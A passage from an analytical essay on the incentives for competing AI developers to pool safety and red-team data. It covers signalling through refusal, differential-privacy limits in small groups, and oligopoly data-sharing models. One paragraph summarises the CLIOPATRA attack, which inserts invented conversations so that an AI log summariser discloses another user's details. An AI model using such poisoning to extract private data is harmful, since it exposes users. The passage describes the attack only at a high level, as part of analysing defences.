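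A developer can give itself away without ever naming a price. Suppose there are 100 developers, counting small ones, and 30 of them had a serious incident last year. An organiser invites them all to join a pool. Those with an incident join with probability 0.3, and those without one join with probability 0.9. On average, the result is:

| | Join | Refuse | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had a serious incident | 9 | 21 | 30 |
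| Had none | 63 | 7 | 70 |
| Share with an incident | 12.5% | 75% | 30% |

Before the invitation, an outsider who knew these rates would have put the chance that any given developer had an incident at 30%. After a refusal, the outsider puts it at 75%:

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{0.3 \times 0.7 + 0.7 \times 0.1} = 0.75.$$

The 28 refusers gave the pool no data, but they all fall under the same suspicion, including the seven that had nothing to hide. Their absence also makes the pool's data misleading, because even a perfectly accurate count of its members' incidents would give a rate of 12.5% when the true rate is 30%.

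Adding noise to the pool's output does not hide what a refusal reveals. Developers with an incident are seven times as likely to refuse as developers without one, and differential privacy allows that ratio only if ε is at least ln 7, or about 1.95. A pool that publishes its membership list along with counts at ε = 0.1 may therefore reveal far more through the list than through the counts.

### Offers that hide a refusal, and offers that nobody can avoid

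One solution is to make a refusal uninformative. *Approximately Optimal Auctions for Selling Privacy when Costs are Correlated with Data* (Fleischer and Lyu, 2012) does this by offering different prices for different data, chosen so that everyone is equally likely to accept. Each person sees the whole list of prices, accepts or refuses without stating a v, and reveals their data only after accepting.

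Suppose that v is spread evenly between zero and $100 million among developers without an incident, and between zero and $1 billion among developers with one. To get 90% of each group to accept at ε = 0.1, the organiser should offer to pay $9 million if a developer turns out to have had no incident and $90 million if it had one. Of the 100 developers, ten now refuse, and on average three of them had an incident. The outsider's estimate of the chance that a refuser had an incident therefore stays at 30%. The members are also a fair sample, so the organiser can estimate the total number of developers with an incident by dividing the number among members by 0.9.

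The method relies on two strong assumptions, that the organiser can verify the data and that everybody knows how v is distributed in each group. An organiser could perhaps learn those distributions by surveying thousands of patients, but is unlikely to learn them from a handful of companies that have never sold such data. The scheme would also pay a developer ten times as much for having had an incident, which would be awkward to defend even if no developer caused one to get the money.

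The payments could also reveal incidents. Anyone who saw a developer receive $90 million would know that it had one, so Fleischer and Lyu add random noise to each payment. In this example, their formula gives noise with a typical size of $810 million. The noise averages zero, and they require only that people do not expect to lose by joining. But a developer with an expected payment of $9 million would have almost an even chance of owing the pool money, and few boards would agree to that.

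Ligett and Roth (2012), in *Take it or Leave it*, do not need to know how v is distributed. They begin with a puzzle about the εv model. A surveyor offers a woman $100 to take part in a survey that protects her answers and her decision whether to take part with the same ε. If her privacy cost depends only on ε, it is the same whether she accepts or refuses, because ε describes the whole survey and not her choice. She should therefore accept even one cent. People do not behave like this, so Ligett and Roth count toward a person's privacy cost only the stages of the survey that use something the person provided. Everyone provides a decision, and those who accept also provide data.

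In Ligett and Roth's procedure, a surveyor offers random strangers a fixed price for their data. If too few accept, the surveyor raises the price and tries a new group, stopping once nearly everyone in a group accepts. That group is close to a fair sample because so few of its members refused. Ligett and Roth call the first stage the "Harassment Mechanism". People can refuse the offer but cannot avoid being asked, and refusing may reveal something about them without earning them any money. Some may therefore accept less than their data are worth to them, since refusing could also reduce their privacy. This weakens the participation constraint, because people do at least as well by accepting as by refusing but might have been better off if nobody had asked.

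The method also needs many people who have not already received an offer. The first round alone takes 10,000 people to keep the error within ten percentage points. If an organiser raised its offer to the same few developers, they would learn to wait for the next one.

If a government or an industry body announces that it has invited every leading developer to join a safety pool, each of them has to answer in public, and silence will look like a refusal. The Frontier Model Forum publishes its member list, so outsiders can already see which companies are missing. But they may not know whether those companies turned down an invitation or never received one.

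### When suspicion persuades developers to join

In Ligett and Roth's account, people bear the harm of refusing so that the surveyor can get a good sample. An older argument in economics suggests that this harm could be enough on its own to make all developers contribute to the pool. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, and Sanford Grossman, working independently that year, considered a seller who can prove the truth about a product or stay silent. They concluded that the seller will disclose even bad news, because buyers will assume that silence hides something worse.

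Suppose developers had 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 serious incidents last year, with each number equally likely, and any developer can prove its number. If all of them stay silent, customers assume the average, which is 2. Developers with 0 or 1 gain by proving their number. Customers then know that a silent developer had at least 2 and assume an average of 3, so developers with 2 also prove their number. The average for the silent group rises to 3.5, and developers with 3 do the same. Only those with 4 have nothing to gain, and customers can now infer their number from their silence. Economists call this process unravelling.

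In such a market, privacy has little value to most developers, because a good record is worth showing. Chen and colleagues allow for this by letting a disclosure have a positive effect on someone's welfare. For the 100 developers, the suspicion that falls on those who refuse is a reason to join. Suppose a developer loses $200 million if outsiders are certain that it had an incident, and proportionately less if they are unsure. If it refuses, outsiders put the chance of an incident at 75%, which costs it $150 million. If it joins, they put the chance at 12.5%, which costs it $25 million, before they learn anything from the pool's output. The developer is therefore $125 million better off as a member, even if it learns nothing from the pool.

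That should persuade some of the refusers to join, and the pressure on the rest to join would not fall much. If 80% of the developers with an incident and 98% of the others joined, the estimated probability of an incident would be 81% for a refuser and 26% for a member. Joining would still be worth about $110 million.

Unravelling is complete only if disclosure is free and everyone knows that the developer has the information. Neither condition holds for AI developers. In the example with 0 to 4 incidents, suppose that proving the number costs as much as being suspected of 1.2 extra incidents. Developers with 0 or 1 will still disclose. Once they have, a developer with 2 would improve its reputation by only one incident, from 3 to 2, so it stays silent, as do those with 3 or 4. Lawyers' fees and lost trade secrets could therefore stop the process before the worst records come out. Customers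 also can't be sure that a developer has the information if it can plausibly say that it keeps no records. They then cannot tell a company that is hiding failures from one that never looked for them, and a company that expects to find failures has a reason not to look.

A developer can also join a pool without disclosing much of its record, and the pressure to avoid suspicion applies only to what outsiders can see. If they see only a list of members, a developer can escape suspicion by joining and contributing very little, and once every developer has done so, outsiders learn nothing from the list. If the organiser publishes how much each member has contributed, members also face pressure to contribute, but they lose some of the privacy that the pool promised them. Keeping the membership secret would protect refusers, including the seven with nothing to hide, but it would remove the suspicion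 that might have persuaded the other 21 to join.

A refusal reveals less when developers have more innocent reasons to refuse. Suppose 40% of the developers without an incident stay out, rather than 10%, because they fear antitrust trouble or do not want to help a rival. A refusal then raises the outsider's estimate of the chance that a developer has had an incident from 30% to only 43%. The greater the drawbacks of joining that are unrelated to safety, the easier it is for a developer with a bad record to stay out without attracting suspicion.

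## Why privacy noise works for crowds and fails for six companies

A developer would have less reason to refuse to join if the pool's output barely depended on its data. Differential privacy can achieve this for one person in a large crowd by adding noise, with little loss of accuracy. With only six companies, noise large enough to hide one company's data would also make the result much less accurate, and better software would not fix this.

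### Protecting a log entry and protecting a developer

A differential privacy guarantee means little until someone specifies the unit it protects. Record-level protection hides one log entry or one user, while developer-level protection hides everything one developer contributes.

Suppose six developers each contribute 10,000 red-team log entries, and the pool publishes the share of the 60,000 attacks that succeeded. To protect individual entries at ε = 0.5, the pool adds noise to the number of successes, typically changing it by about 2. The published share is within a hundredth of a percentage point of the true share in 95% of cases.

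This guarantee gives a developer as a whole almost no protection. Changing one entry alters the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε, so changing k entries, one after another, alters it by a factor of at most e^(kε). Computer scientists call this group privacy, and Ghosh and Roth use it to prove their lower bound. For a developer with 10,000 entries the factor is e^5000, a number with 2,172 digits. No probability can exceed 1, so a limit that high rules nothing out. If the other five developers shared their success counts, they could subtract them from the published total and estimate the sixth developer's success rate to within about 0.06 percentage points.

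Record-level protection can fail red-teamers too. In the dataset that Anthropic released, the busiest 50 or so crowdworkers wrote more than 600 attacks each on average. For someone with 600 entries, an ε of 0.5 per entry becomes a factor of e^300. The pool could protect a larger unit instead, but the noise would have to grow in proportion:

| Unit protected at ε = 0.5 | Entries in the unit | Typical noise in the count | 95% range for the success rate |
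|---|---|---|---|
| One log entry | 1 | 2 | ±0.01 points |
| One red-teamer | 600 | 1,200 | ±6 points |
| One developer | 10,000 | 20,000 | ±100 points |

With developer-level protection, the noise could turn a success rate of zero into one of 100%.

Capping each person's contributions helps with red-teamers. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, 2026) adds up each user's contributions and scales the total down if it exceeds a fixed limit. If the pool counted at most 50 entries per red-teamer, the range in the table would shrink from ±6 points to ±0.5, but the result would underweight the busiest people. The pool would also have to know which entries came from the same person, and a freelancer might work for three developers. *ULDP-FL* (2023) points out that protection applied separately within each organisation does not account for people with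 records in several.

Capping each developer's contribution does not solve the problem. The pool could scale down each developer's 10,000 entries to count as one, but the total would shrink from 60,000 to six, and the noise would be as large relative to the total as before.

### The same question for 10,000 people and for six companies

Suppose the pool asks each of n contributors a yes-or-no question and publishes the share that answered yes. For six developers, the question might be whether an attack like the one on the mailbox agent works on their own product. One answer can move the share by 1/n, so the Laplace noise on the share needs a scale of 1/(nε). The expected size of Laplace noise equals its scale. For an expected error of 0.1, or ten percentage points, the pool therefore needs

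$$\frac{1}{n\varepsilon} = 0.1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \varepsilon = \frac{10}{n}.$$

If every contributor has $1 million at stake and the privacy cost is εv, a crowd and a group of six compare as follows:

| | 10,000 people | Six companies |
|---|---|---|
| ε for an expected error of 0.1 | 0.001 | 1.67 |
| Largest change in any output's probability (factor) | 1.001 | 5.3 |
| Privacy cost per contributor | $1,000 | $1.67 million |
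| Total privacy cost | $10 million | $10 million |

The total privacy loss is the same in both cases because the accuracy target fixes nε at 10. Among 10,000 people, each person's share is small enough that some might accept it for a modest payment or out of goodwill, whereas each of the six companies has to bear a sixth of the total.

The formula εv gives $1.67 million, more than each company has at stake, so it doesn't work for an ε this large. Ghosh and Roth use it only for ε below 1. The underlying guarantee is that a contributor keeps at least a fraction e^−ε of its expected payoff. At ε = 1.67 that is 19%, so the company could lose up to about $810,000 of its $1 million.

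The six companies also get an inaccurate answer in return. An error of 0.1 in the share is an error of 0.6 in the count. If the true count is three, rounding the noisy count to the nearest whole number gives three only 57% of the time. At ε = 0.1, the noise in the count would typically be around 10, although the true count cannot be more than six.

Similar difficulties arise in federated learning, in which several organisations train a model together without sharing their raw data. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *On Privacy and Personalization in Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, studied the version with a few large participants, such as banks or hospitals. They argue that protecting a whole organisation reduces accuracy more when there are few participants, that participants in different jurisdictions may need different levels of protection, and that hiding an organisation's entire dataset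 may be stricter than necessary. They prefer to protect individual records and let each organisation choose its own ε.

This makes sense for hospitals, because the patients are the ones who need protection. It would also suit the users whose prompts appear in AI developers' logs. But a developer that fears a lawsuit or a stronger rival wants protection for itself, and a guarantee for its users doesn't provide that.

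### The most that a pool can reveal

Group privacy also limits what the whole pool can teach anyone. Suppose the pool gives developer-level protection at ε = 0.1. Compare the output it produces from the real data with the output it would produce if all six developers submitted blank files. Replacing one developer's data with a blank file changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^0.1. Replacing all six changes it by at most

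$$e^{6 \times 0.1} = e^{0.6} \approx 1.82.$$

The limit applies to everything that follows from the output, including whether an engineer who reads it finds a flaw. If the engineer would find the flaw 30% of the time without the six developers' data, the data can raise that chance to at most 55%. A member of the pool already knows its own logs, so it can learn only from the other five contributions, and its chance rises from 30% to at most 49%.

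These are upper limits, and a real pool would probably fall well short of them because it would have to divide its ε among many flaws. The limits are also relative to a member's own chance of finding a flaw, so the pool adds least where its members most need help. A member with a 2% chance of finding an obscure flaw alone would have at most a 3.3% chance with the pool.

The bound that protects contributors from harm therefore also limits the pool's usefulness. In the joining inequality, a small ε reduces the privacy cost and the competitive loss, but it also reduces the safety gain and the safety spillover. It does not reduce the bills for lawyers, redaction and secure transfer. As ε approaches zero, only those bills remain, and a developer would join only if someone paid it to do so.

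A crowd avoids this problem because it has so many members. If 10,000 people each contribute data at ε = 0.001, their combined data can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to e^10, or about 22,000, while one person's data can change it by at most about 0.1%. The pool can therefore reveal a fact about the population almost with certainty but very little about any one person. With six developers, most useful facts about the group are facts about particular companies.

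Pai and Roth describe a similar divide in game theory. They imagine a navigation service that asks drivers where they are going and recommends routes. One driver's choice hardly affects anyone else's journey, so the service can recommend good routes while revealing almost nothing about each driver's destination to the others. They say this cannot work in small games, where each player's result depends heavily on what the others do. The market for frontier AI models looks like a small game, because one company's better email agent can take customers from the other five.

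### How the loss adds up over time

A safety pool would have to publish more than once to stay useful, and every release reduces privacy. Under basic composition, the simplest rule, the values of ε add up, so twelve quarterly releases at ε = 0.1 total 1.2 after three years. By then, a 1% risk of a lawsuit could have risen to 3.3%, compared with at most 1.1% after a single release.

The limit on how much a reader can learn rises at the same rate as the privacy loss. Over the three years, the six developers' data could change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to e^7.2, or about 1,300. A reader could therefore learn far more from twelve releases than from one, but only because each developer had given up twelve times as much privacy.

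*Composition of Differential Privacy* (2022) compares a limit on total privacy loss to a financial budget that a system's designer divides among the system's parts. If the six developers insisted on a total of 0.1 for all three years, each quarterly release would get about 0.008, and the noise in a count of developers would typically be about 120.

One release can also use up the privacy budget quickly if it contains many figures. Suppose the pool sorts incidents into 20 categories and publishes a count for each, adding noise at ε = 0.1 per count. Adding or removing one incident affects only one count, so the release uses 0.1 of the budget at record level. But a large developer may have incidents in every category and so affect all 20 counts. Even if each developer adds at most one to each count, the release uses 20 times 0.1, or 2, at developer level.

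### Systems that analyse AI logs

The results of systems that summarise AI conversations and similar text with differential privacy fit this pattern. These systems protect conversations, uploads or individual users, and they usually have thousands of contributions to draw on.

The idea partly grew out of Clio, which Anthropic uses to study how people use its models. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) describes how Clio removes personal details, groups similar chats, drops small groups (for instance, those with fewer than 50 chats) and has a language model grade the summaries for privacy. None of these steps gives a formal guarantee. Razeghi reports that the *CLIOPATRA* attack inserts invented conversations to make the system disclose sensitive details from another person's conversation. In a safety pool, every rival would be allowed to add records, so such an attack would be easy to attempt.

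Urania is a differentially private alternative from Google researchers (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025, *Urania*). It groups conversations with a noisy clustering method, counts the keywords in each group with added noise, and has a language model write a summary from those keywords alone. Its privacy guarantee applies at the level of a single conversation.

Liu, Cohen and colleagues tested Urania on public chatbot conversations and measured what share of the topics found by a non-private system Urania also found. The share was 91% with no noise, 72% at the loosest private setting and 8% at the strictest. Adding up the ε used at each stage gives about 17 for the loosest setting and 5 for the strictest. Even the strictest setting allowed one conversation to change the probability of an output by a factor of up to 148.

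The summaries themselves fared better. When a language model compared private and non-private summaries, it chose the private one 62–70% of the time, perhaps because the keywords kept it short and focused. But when the model scored each type separately, both averaged below 1.4 out of 5.

Google also uses differential privacy in its Recorder app, which transcribes speech on Pixel phones. A language model running in sealed hardware sorts transcripts into topics such as reminders and business meetings, and the system releases only noisy totals. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes the guarantee as user-level with ε = 1. The technical paper on the system, *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025), defines the protected unit as currently a single upload from a device. The two descriptions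 agree only if each user uploads once per release. Someone with ten uploads in the same release would have a guarantee of ε = 10 for all of them together.

Even the cap on contributions can leak information in this type of system. Google's software sets it near the 83rd percentile of what users contribute. Cheu and colleagues show that if the software calculated that percentile exactly, an attacker could add 99 invented uploads to one person's real one, chosen so that the percentile equalled that person's value. They therefore add noise to the percentile as well. In a pool of six companies, five rivals would need few or no invented uploads, because together they would already know five of the six contributions.

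Razeghi's system, DP-SPIN, starts from a fixed list of themes, adds up how strongly each appears in the records, and publishes noisy totals for the leading ones. A language model then writes a summary from those totals. With user-level protection on Amazon and Yelp reviews, the best versions kept nearly all the weight of the main themes. With record-level protection at ε = 1, the system's summary of 2,000 consumer complaints reported moderate support for the theme of incorrect information on credit reports and low support for themes such as identity theft.

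Developers could use a summary like this to learn which broad problems are common, but it would be unlikely to help them with a rare attack. Razeghi tested this by planting a known theme in varying numbers of records, and the theme seldom reached the published list when only a few records contained it. The attack on the mailbox agent would probably have been left out too, unless other developers had found similar ones.

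Synthetic text from a generator trained with added noise keeps more of the original records' form. According to *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), this method gives the best quality when there is enough private data and computing power. Çano and Habernal (2025), in *Differentially-private text generation degrades output language quality*, tested it with five language models, three text collections and four privacy levels. Stronger privacy made the texts at least 77% shorter and at least 9% less grammatical, and classifiers that used them became less accurate. A red-team transcript shortened by three-quarters would probably lose the steps that made the attack work.

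### Looser definitions, more members and a larger ε

One reply is that the original definition is too strict. A common relaxation allows a small exception, δ (delta):

$$\Pr(A(D) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon} \cdot \Pr(A(D') \in S) + \delta.$$

δ has to be tiny, because at δ = 0.05 a pool could publish everyone's full logs one time in 20 and still satisfy the definition. With δ at one in 100,000, the exception barely affects the limit on what six developers' data can reveal. At ε = 0.1, it adds less than a hundredth of a percentage point to the 55% limit on the engineer's chance of finding the flaw.

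Dwork explains in *Differential privacy: getting more for less* that the relaxed definition mainly helps when a system makes many releases, because loose bounds on the total privacy loss force the system to add more noise than it needs. The definition allows bell-shaped Gaussian noise, which has to grow only with the square root of the number of releases. For k releases of a count and a total ε below 1, Laplace noise needs a standard deviation of about 1.4k/ε in each release. By the standard formula that Razeghi gives, Gaussian noise needs about 4.8√k/ε when δ is one in 100,000. The two are roughly equal at 12 releases, or three years of quarterly reports. At 1,200 releases, the Gaussian noise would be a tenth as large, which would greatly help a company that runs queries every day but not a small pool that reports four times a year.

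Dwork also discusses privacy amplification, in which a system uses a secret random sample of its contributors and each of them gets extra protection because they may have been left out. A survey can ignore nine people in ten and still be useful, but a pool of six developers would lose half its material by using only three. Liu, Hu and colleagues note that in small federations every organisation typically takes part in every round.

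Recruiting more members is a better solution, at least for common problems. The Open Secure AI Alliance, which proposed the SAFE exchange, has more than 120 members. If 120 organisations answered a yes-or-no question at ε = 0.1 each, the expected error in the share would be about eight percentage points, small enough to distinguish a failure that affects half of them from one that affects a tenth.

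If only the six largest developers have data on a flaw, the same factor of 1.82 limits what the pool can reveal about it, however many other organisations join. Six positive answers among 120 would also be hard to detect under noise with a typical size of 10.

Far more companies deploy AI agents than develop them, and the deployers know about different failures. Suppose 1,000 businesses use the same developer's email agent and report whether it has leaked files. At ε = 0.1 each, the pool could publish the share with an expected error of one percentage point. This would protect each business well but not the developer, whose product affects all 1,000 answers. If all those answers changed, the guarantee would limit the change in the probability of any published result only to a factor of e^100. Such a pool could work without the developer's consent, though the businesses could report what the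 agent did but seldom why.

The remaining option is to accept a large ε. At ε = 5, the noise in a count of six developers would typically be about 0.2, and rounding would give the right answer 92% of the time. The formal guarantee is very weak, because it would allow a 1% chance of a lawsuit to rise to 99%. But ε describes the worst case, and real attackers may learn much less than it allows.

Sun, Schlegel and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this in *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text*. They tried to infer from synthetic text whether a particular record was in the original data, and scored their attacks on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For high-risk records, such as unusual ones, the best attacks scored 0.79–0.83 against text generated without differential privacy and 0.55–0.65 against text generated with it, across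 the five privacy levels tested.

About a tenth of the records accounted for some 40% of the remaining leakage, and the noise protected unusual records less than random ones. Sun and colleagues could not predict from a record's characteristics whether it would leak, so a developer could not remove the risky entries beforehand. They tested single records, but someone trying to find out whether a developer had contributed 10,000 entries would have much more evidence to combine.

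The worst case is also easy to bring about for a simple count of six companies. If five developers share their answers and subtract them from the published total, they can infer the sixth's answer. At ε = 5, they would be right at least 92% of the time, so the sixth would have to rely on its rivals' promises not to try.

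## When helping a rival costs more than the data are worth

Even if all six developers kept such a promise, a contributor could lose money, because rivals could use its logs to improve their products and win over some of its customers.

Models of privacy rarely include the loss from helping a rival because most describe people who do not compete with each other. A patient in a medical study may pay more for insurance if the results expose her illness, but she loses nothing when the study helps other patients. A small enough ε would limit a developer's loss, but in a pool of six it would also hide what the members joined to learn. A developer needs a model of its market to estimate its competitive loss.

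### What rivals gain from sharing forecasts

In the 1980s several economists asked whether competing firms would share what they knew about demand. Vives (1984), in *Duopoly information equilibrium*, considered two firms that sell similar products, each with its own imperfect forecast. When the firms compete by setting prices, each does better by sharing its forecast, whatever the other does, but when they compete by choosing how much to produce, each does better by withholding it. Gal-Or (1985), in *Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, also found that firms choosing their output would share nothing, however closely their forecasts were related.

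The answer changes because firms respond differently to a rival's output than to its price. When one firm produces more, the market price falls and its rival does best to cut back. A forecast of strong demand is therefore worth more to a firm if its rival does not have it, since otherwise both will expand and drive the price down. When one firm raises its price, its rival can profitably raise its own. If both expect strong demand, both will charge more, and each benefits from the other's increase.

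Raith (1993), in *A general model of information sharing in oligopoly*, showed that nearly all earlier models were special cases of a single model. Currarini and Feri, in *Information sharing in oligopoly*, trace its results to two effects. A firm gains when its rivals learn more about its costs or demand, because they can predict its behaviour better. When rivals learn more about their own costs or demand, the firm gains if they compete on price but loses if they compete on output. A red-team log that reveals a common weakness has the second effect, since rivals learn about their own products from it.

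These results change if a firm must reveal its forecast to see anyone else's, as under a give-to-get rule. With n firms choosing their output and all trying to forecast the same demand, Currarini and Feri report that a pool of everyone's forecasts pays only if

$$\text{similarity of the products} < \frac{2}{n+1},$$

where 0 means that the products do not compete and 1 means that they are identical. The limit is 0.67 for two firms and 0.29 for six, so a give-to-get rule would persuade six firms to pool their forecasts only if their products were quite different. Smaller groups can sometimes do better. Two firms may share even when all the products are identical, provided that everyone's forecasts tend to contain the same errors. Each partner then learns something about what the outsiders believe without telling them anything.

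A forecast helps a firm decide how much to sell or what to charge, but the mailbox logs would improve the product itself, so they require a different model.

### When better data lower a rival's costs

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2023), in *Strategic Data Sharing between Competitors*, study companies that use data to train models, which in turn make their products cheaper to supply. With n records, a company's cost per unit is

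$$c(n) = a + \frac{b}{n^{\beta}}.$$

Here a is the cost with a perfect model, b sets how much money better data can save, and β reflects how easy the task is to learn. When the task is hard, β is small and extra records stay useful for longer.

The formula can also describe the cost of accidents. When an email agent leaks files, its developer pays for refunds, staff time and compensation, and the total grows with the number of customers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses the formula this way, with n standing for the amount of safety-training data.

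Two companies choose how much to sell, and the price each can charge falls as either sells more:

$$p_1 = 1 - q_1 - \gamma q_2.$$

The number γ measures how easily customers can replace one product with the other. At 0 the companies do not compete, and near 1 their products are almost interchangeable. Each company chooses the output that earns it the most, given what the other sells. Solving for both at once gives company 1 an output and a profit of

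$$q_1 = \frac{2 - \gamma - 2c_1 + \gamma c_2}{4 - \gamma^2}, \qquad \text{profit}_1 = q_1^2.$$

So a company sells more when its own costs fall and less when its rival's costs fall, and the second effect grows with γ.

Take a leader with costs of 0.2 and a laggard with costs of 0.4. If they share all their data, both have costs of 0.15. The result for the leader depends on how similar their products are:

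| | Close substitutes (γ = 0.9) | Distant substitutes (γ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's profit without sharing | 0.110 | 0.140 |
| Change from its own lower costs | +0.022 | +0.020 |
| Change from the laggard's lower costs | −0.046 | −0.010 |
| Leader's profit with sharing | 0.086 | 0.149 |
| Laggard's profit without sharing | 0.023 | 0.069 |
| Laggard's profit with sharing | 0.086 | 0.149 |

The second row shows the leader's safety gain in the joining inequality, and the third row shows its competitive loss. The safety gain is about the same in both markets, but the competitive loss is almost five times as large when the products are close substitutes. Hiding the source of the data would not change the gain or the loss. The small mismatch in the last column is due to rounding.

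Sharing cuts the leader's costs by 0.05 and the laggard's by 0.25, so the leader sells more only if 2 × 0.05 is greater than γ × 0.25, which means γ must be below 0.4. If the companies compete on price, the threshold under Tsoy and Konstantinov's condition is slightly lower, at about 0.37. If businesses could easily move their email agents from one developer's model to another's, γ would be closer to 1, while specialised features would lower it.

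Tsoy and Konstantinov prove that a company gains from full sharing only if its rival brings enough data. When β is 1, the rival must hold at least 40% of their combined data if γ is 0.9, and at least 24% if γ is 0.2. Harder tasks lower these thresholds slightly, to about 38% and 20% when β is 0.5. A developer with far more logs than anyone else would therefore be the hardest to recruit, even though its logs would help the others most.

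Companies can also share only part of their data. Tsoy and Konstantinov predict the deal using the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two companies' gains. The costs in the example would arise if β were 1 and the leader had about 2.2 times as many records as the laggard. At γ = 0.9, the laggard would then share all its records and the leader about a tenth of its own. The leader's profit would rise from 0.110 to 0.119 and the laggard's from 0.023 to 0.032.

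Both would therefore join, but the laggard's costs would fall only from 0.40 to 0.33, whereas full sharing would cut them to 0.15. If those costs come from accidents, most of the accidents that full sharing would prevent would still happen. Full sharing with a payment from the laggard to the leader might do better. Full sharing would leave the leader worse off by 0.025 and the laggard better off by 0.063, so any payment between those amounts would benefit both, if the laggard could afford it.

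With more than two companies, the outcome also depends on which companies can exclude others. Tsoy and Konstantinov simulated three or four companies with randomly drawn amounts of data. The company with the most data proposed groups first, and a group formed only if every company invited agreed. Across 10,000 runs per setting, groups were smaller on average when the products were more alike or the task was easier. The simulation did not include a reputational penalty for refusing to share. In a safety pool, such a penalty could make larger groups more attractive.

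### A contract that keeps market shares fixed

Developers may compete more on the quality of their models than on cost. Colin-Mourre, Garrido-Lucero and Loiseau (2026), in *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors*, assume that customers go to the company with the better model and that prices play no part. A company with n records has a model of precision P(n), the probability that a visiting customer accepts what it offers. Its market share and profit are

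$$\text{share}_i = \frac{P_i^{\,r}}{\sum_j P_j^{\,r} + P_{\varnothing}}, \qquad \text{profit}_i = \text{share}_i \times P_i.$$

The number r measures how strongly customers respond to differences in precision, and P∅ is how strongly companies outside the agreement attract them.

Suppose P(x) = x/(x + 100), r is 1 and there are no other companies. The leader has 300 records and the laggard has 100, so their precisions are 0.75 and 0.50. The leader attracts 60% of customers and earns 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45, while the laggard earns 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.20. If they share all their records, both have 400 and a precision of 0.80. They then split the market equally and earn 0.40 each, so the laggard's profit doubles and the leader's falls by a ninth.

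Colin-Mourre and colleagues propose a contract under which every company's profit rises by the same percentage. The company with the most data receives everyone else's records. Each of the others receives just enough records to raise its precision by the same percentage as the leader's, so that no participant gains market share from another. In the example, the leader's precision rises from 0.75 to 0.80, or 6.7%. The laggard therefore needs about 114 records to raise its precision from 0.50 to 0.533.

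| | No sharing | Equal-gain contract | Full sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records the laggard receives | 0 | 14 | 300 |
| Leader's profit | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Laggard's profit | 0.20 | 0.213 | 0.40 |
| Laggard's precision | 0.50 | 0.533 | 0.80 |

The laggard gives 100 records and gets 14 back. That satisfies its participation constraint, since its profit rises, but it learns very little. The leader would still break even if it handed over about 65 records, which would raise the laggard's precision to 0.62. But it would have no financial reason to give more than the minimum it could negotiate.

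The leader would gain from full sharing if customers cared less about precision. If r were below about 0.33, the laggard's improvement would attract too few customers to outweigh the leader's own improvement. The leader would also gain if outsiders already held just over half the market, because some of the laggard's new customers would come from them. The equal-gain contract does not require the companies to agree about r or the outsiders' market share, since neither affects how many records each company receives.

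To see how large the gains might be, Colin-Mourre and colleagues tested the contract on public data from Expedia, a hotel-booking site. They took a random sample of 500,000 records, kept about 41,000 that ended in a booking, and trained models to predict which of 100 groups of hotels a customer had chosen. In the easier versions of the task, a prediction counted as correct if the right group was among the model's top three or five guesses. They then divided 20,000 records among two to ten imaginary companies and calculated each company's profit with the market-share formula.

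The contract raised profits by 8% to 68%. The smallest gain came with two companies, very unequal amounts of data and an easy task. The largest came with several companies, similar amounts of data and the hardest task, in which only the top guess counted. Profits also rose with the number of companies, but Colin-Mourre and colleagues call this result artificial because they kept the total at 20,000 records, so adding companies made the smaller ones more alike.

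No booking companies took part, so the experiment shows how much the models improve with more data but not whether rivals would sign. All the records came from one source and were equally useful on average, whereas red-team logs vary much more. The 40 successful attacks on the mailbox agent are more useful to a rival than the 260 failures. Colin-Mourre and colleagues prove that companies cannot gain by under-reporting how many records they have if extra data bring diminishing returns, but a leader that owed 14 records could still choose the least useful ones. To apply the contract to safety data, an organiser would also have to know how safety improves with each additional record, which would mean training and testing many models on different amounts of data.

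### Findings that neither company could reach alone

An organiser can also choose which findings to pass on. In *Coopetition Against an Amazon*, Gradwohl and Tennenholtz (2020) study two retailers that send their data to a trusted mediator. Each retailer knows something different about every customer and guesses which product the customer wants. A retailer makes a sale only if it guesses correctly, and if both are correct, the customer chooses between them at random.

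Imagine that both retailers guess correctly for 55 of every 100 customers. Only the second is right about another 25, only the first is right about 14, and both are wrong about the remaining six. The second retailer therefore makes 52.5 sales on average and the first makes 41.5. If they share all their data, they always guess correctly and make 50 sales each, so the second retailer refuses to share.

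The mediator can instead reveal a customer's taste only when both retailers would have guessed wrong. The retailers then split the six sales they would both have lost, and their totals rise to 55.5 and 44.5. Neither retailer gives up a customer it would have won on its own. All 100 customers now buy, so no other scheme could produce more total sales.

A safety pool could follow a similar rule. Two developers might each have near misses they cannot explain, one with full reasoning traces and the other with better records of the tools involved. If the cause became clear only from the combined records, the organiser could tell both developers without taking away an advantage either already had. But the organiser would not pass on the mailbox attack, because one developer found it alone. The rule makes joining easier, but it leaves a rival's customers exposed to flaws that another developer has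 already found on its own.

A stronger competitor can change what the retailers are willing to share. If a third company with complete information, the "Amazon" of the title, enters the same market, the second retailer makes 30.8 sales per 100 customers without sharing and the first makes 25.3. With full sharing, each makes 33.3, so both agree to the arrangement that the second retailer refused before. Smaller AI developers might likewise share more freely with each other when they are all competing against a much larger one. But Gradwohl and Tennenholtz also give examples in which two companies' combined data still leave some customers' tastes uncertain, and a stronger competitor's arrival makes sharing less worthwhile.

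They assume that companies report honestly to the mediator, partly because such services often already store the data. The organiser of a safety pool would not normally store developers' logs.

### When a rival's accident is costly too

None of these models includes the safety spillover, the benefit a developer gets when a rival has fewer accidents. The example with 300 and 100 records can be extended to include it. If 1 − P is a company's chance of a serious accident in a year, full sharing cuts the leader's chance from 25% to 20% and the laggard's from 50% to 20%.

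Let K be what the leader loses if the laggard has an accident, as a fraction of the value of the whole market. This loss is separate from customers who choose between the two companies on quality, since the market-share formula already counts them. The leader does better with full sharing if

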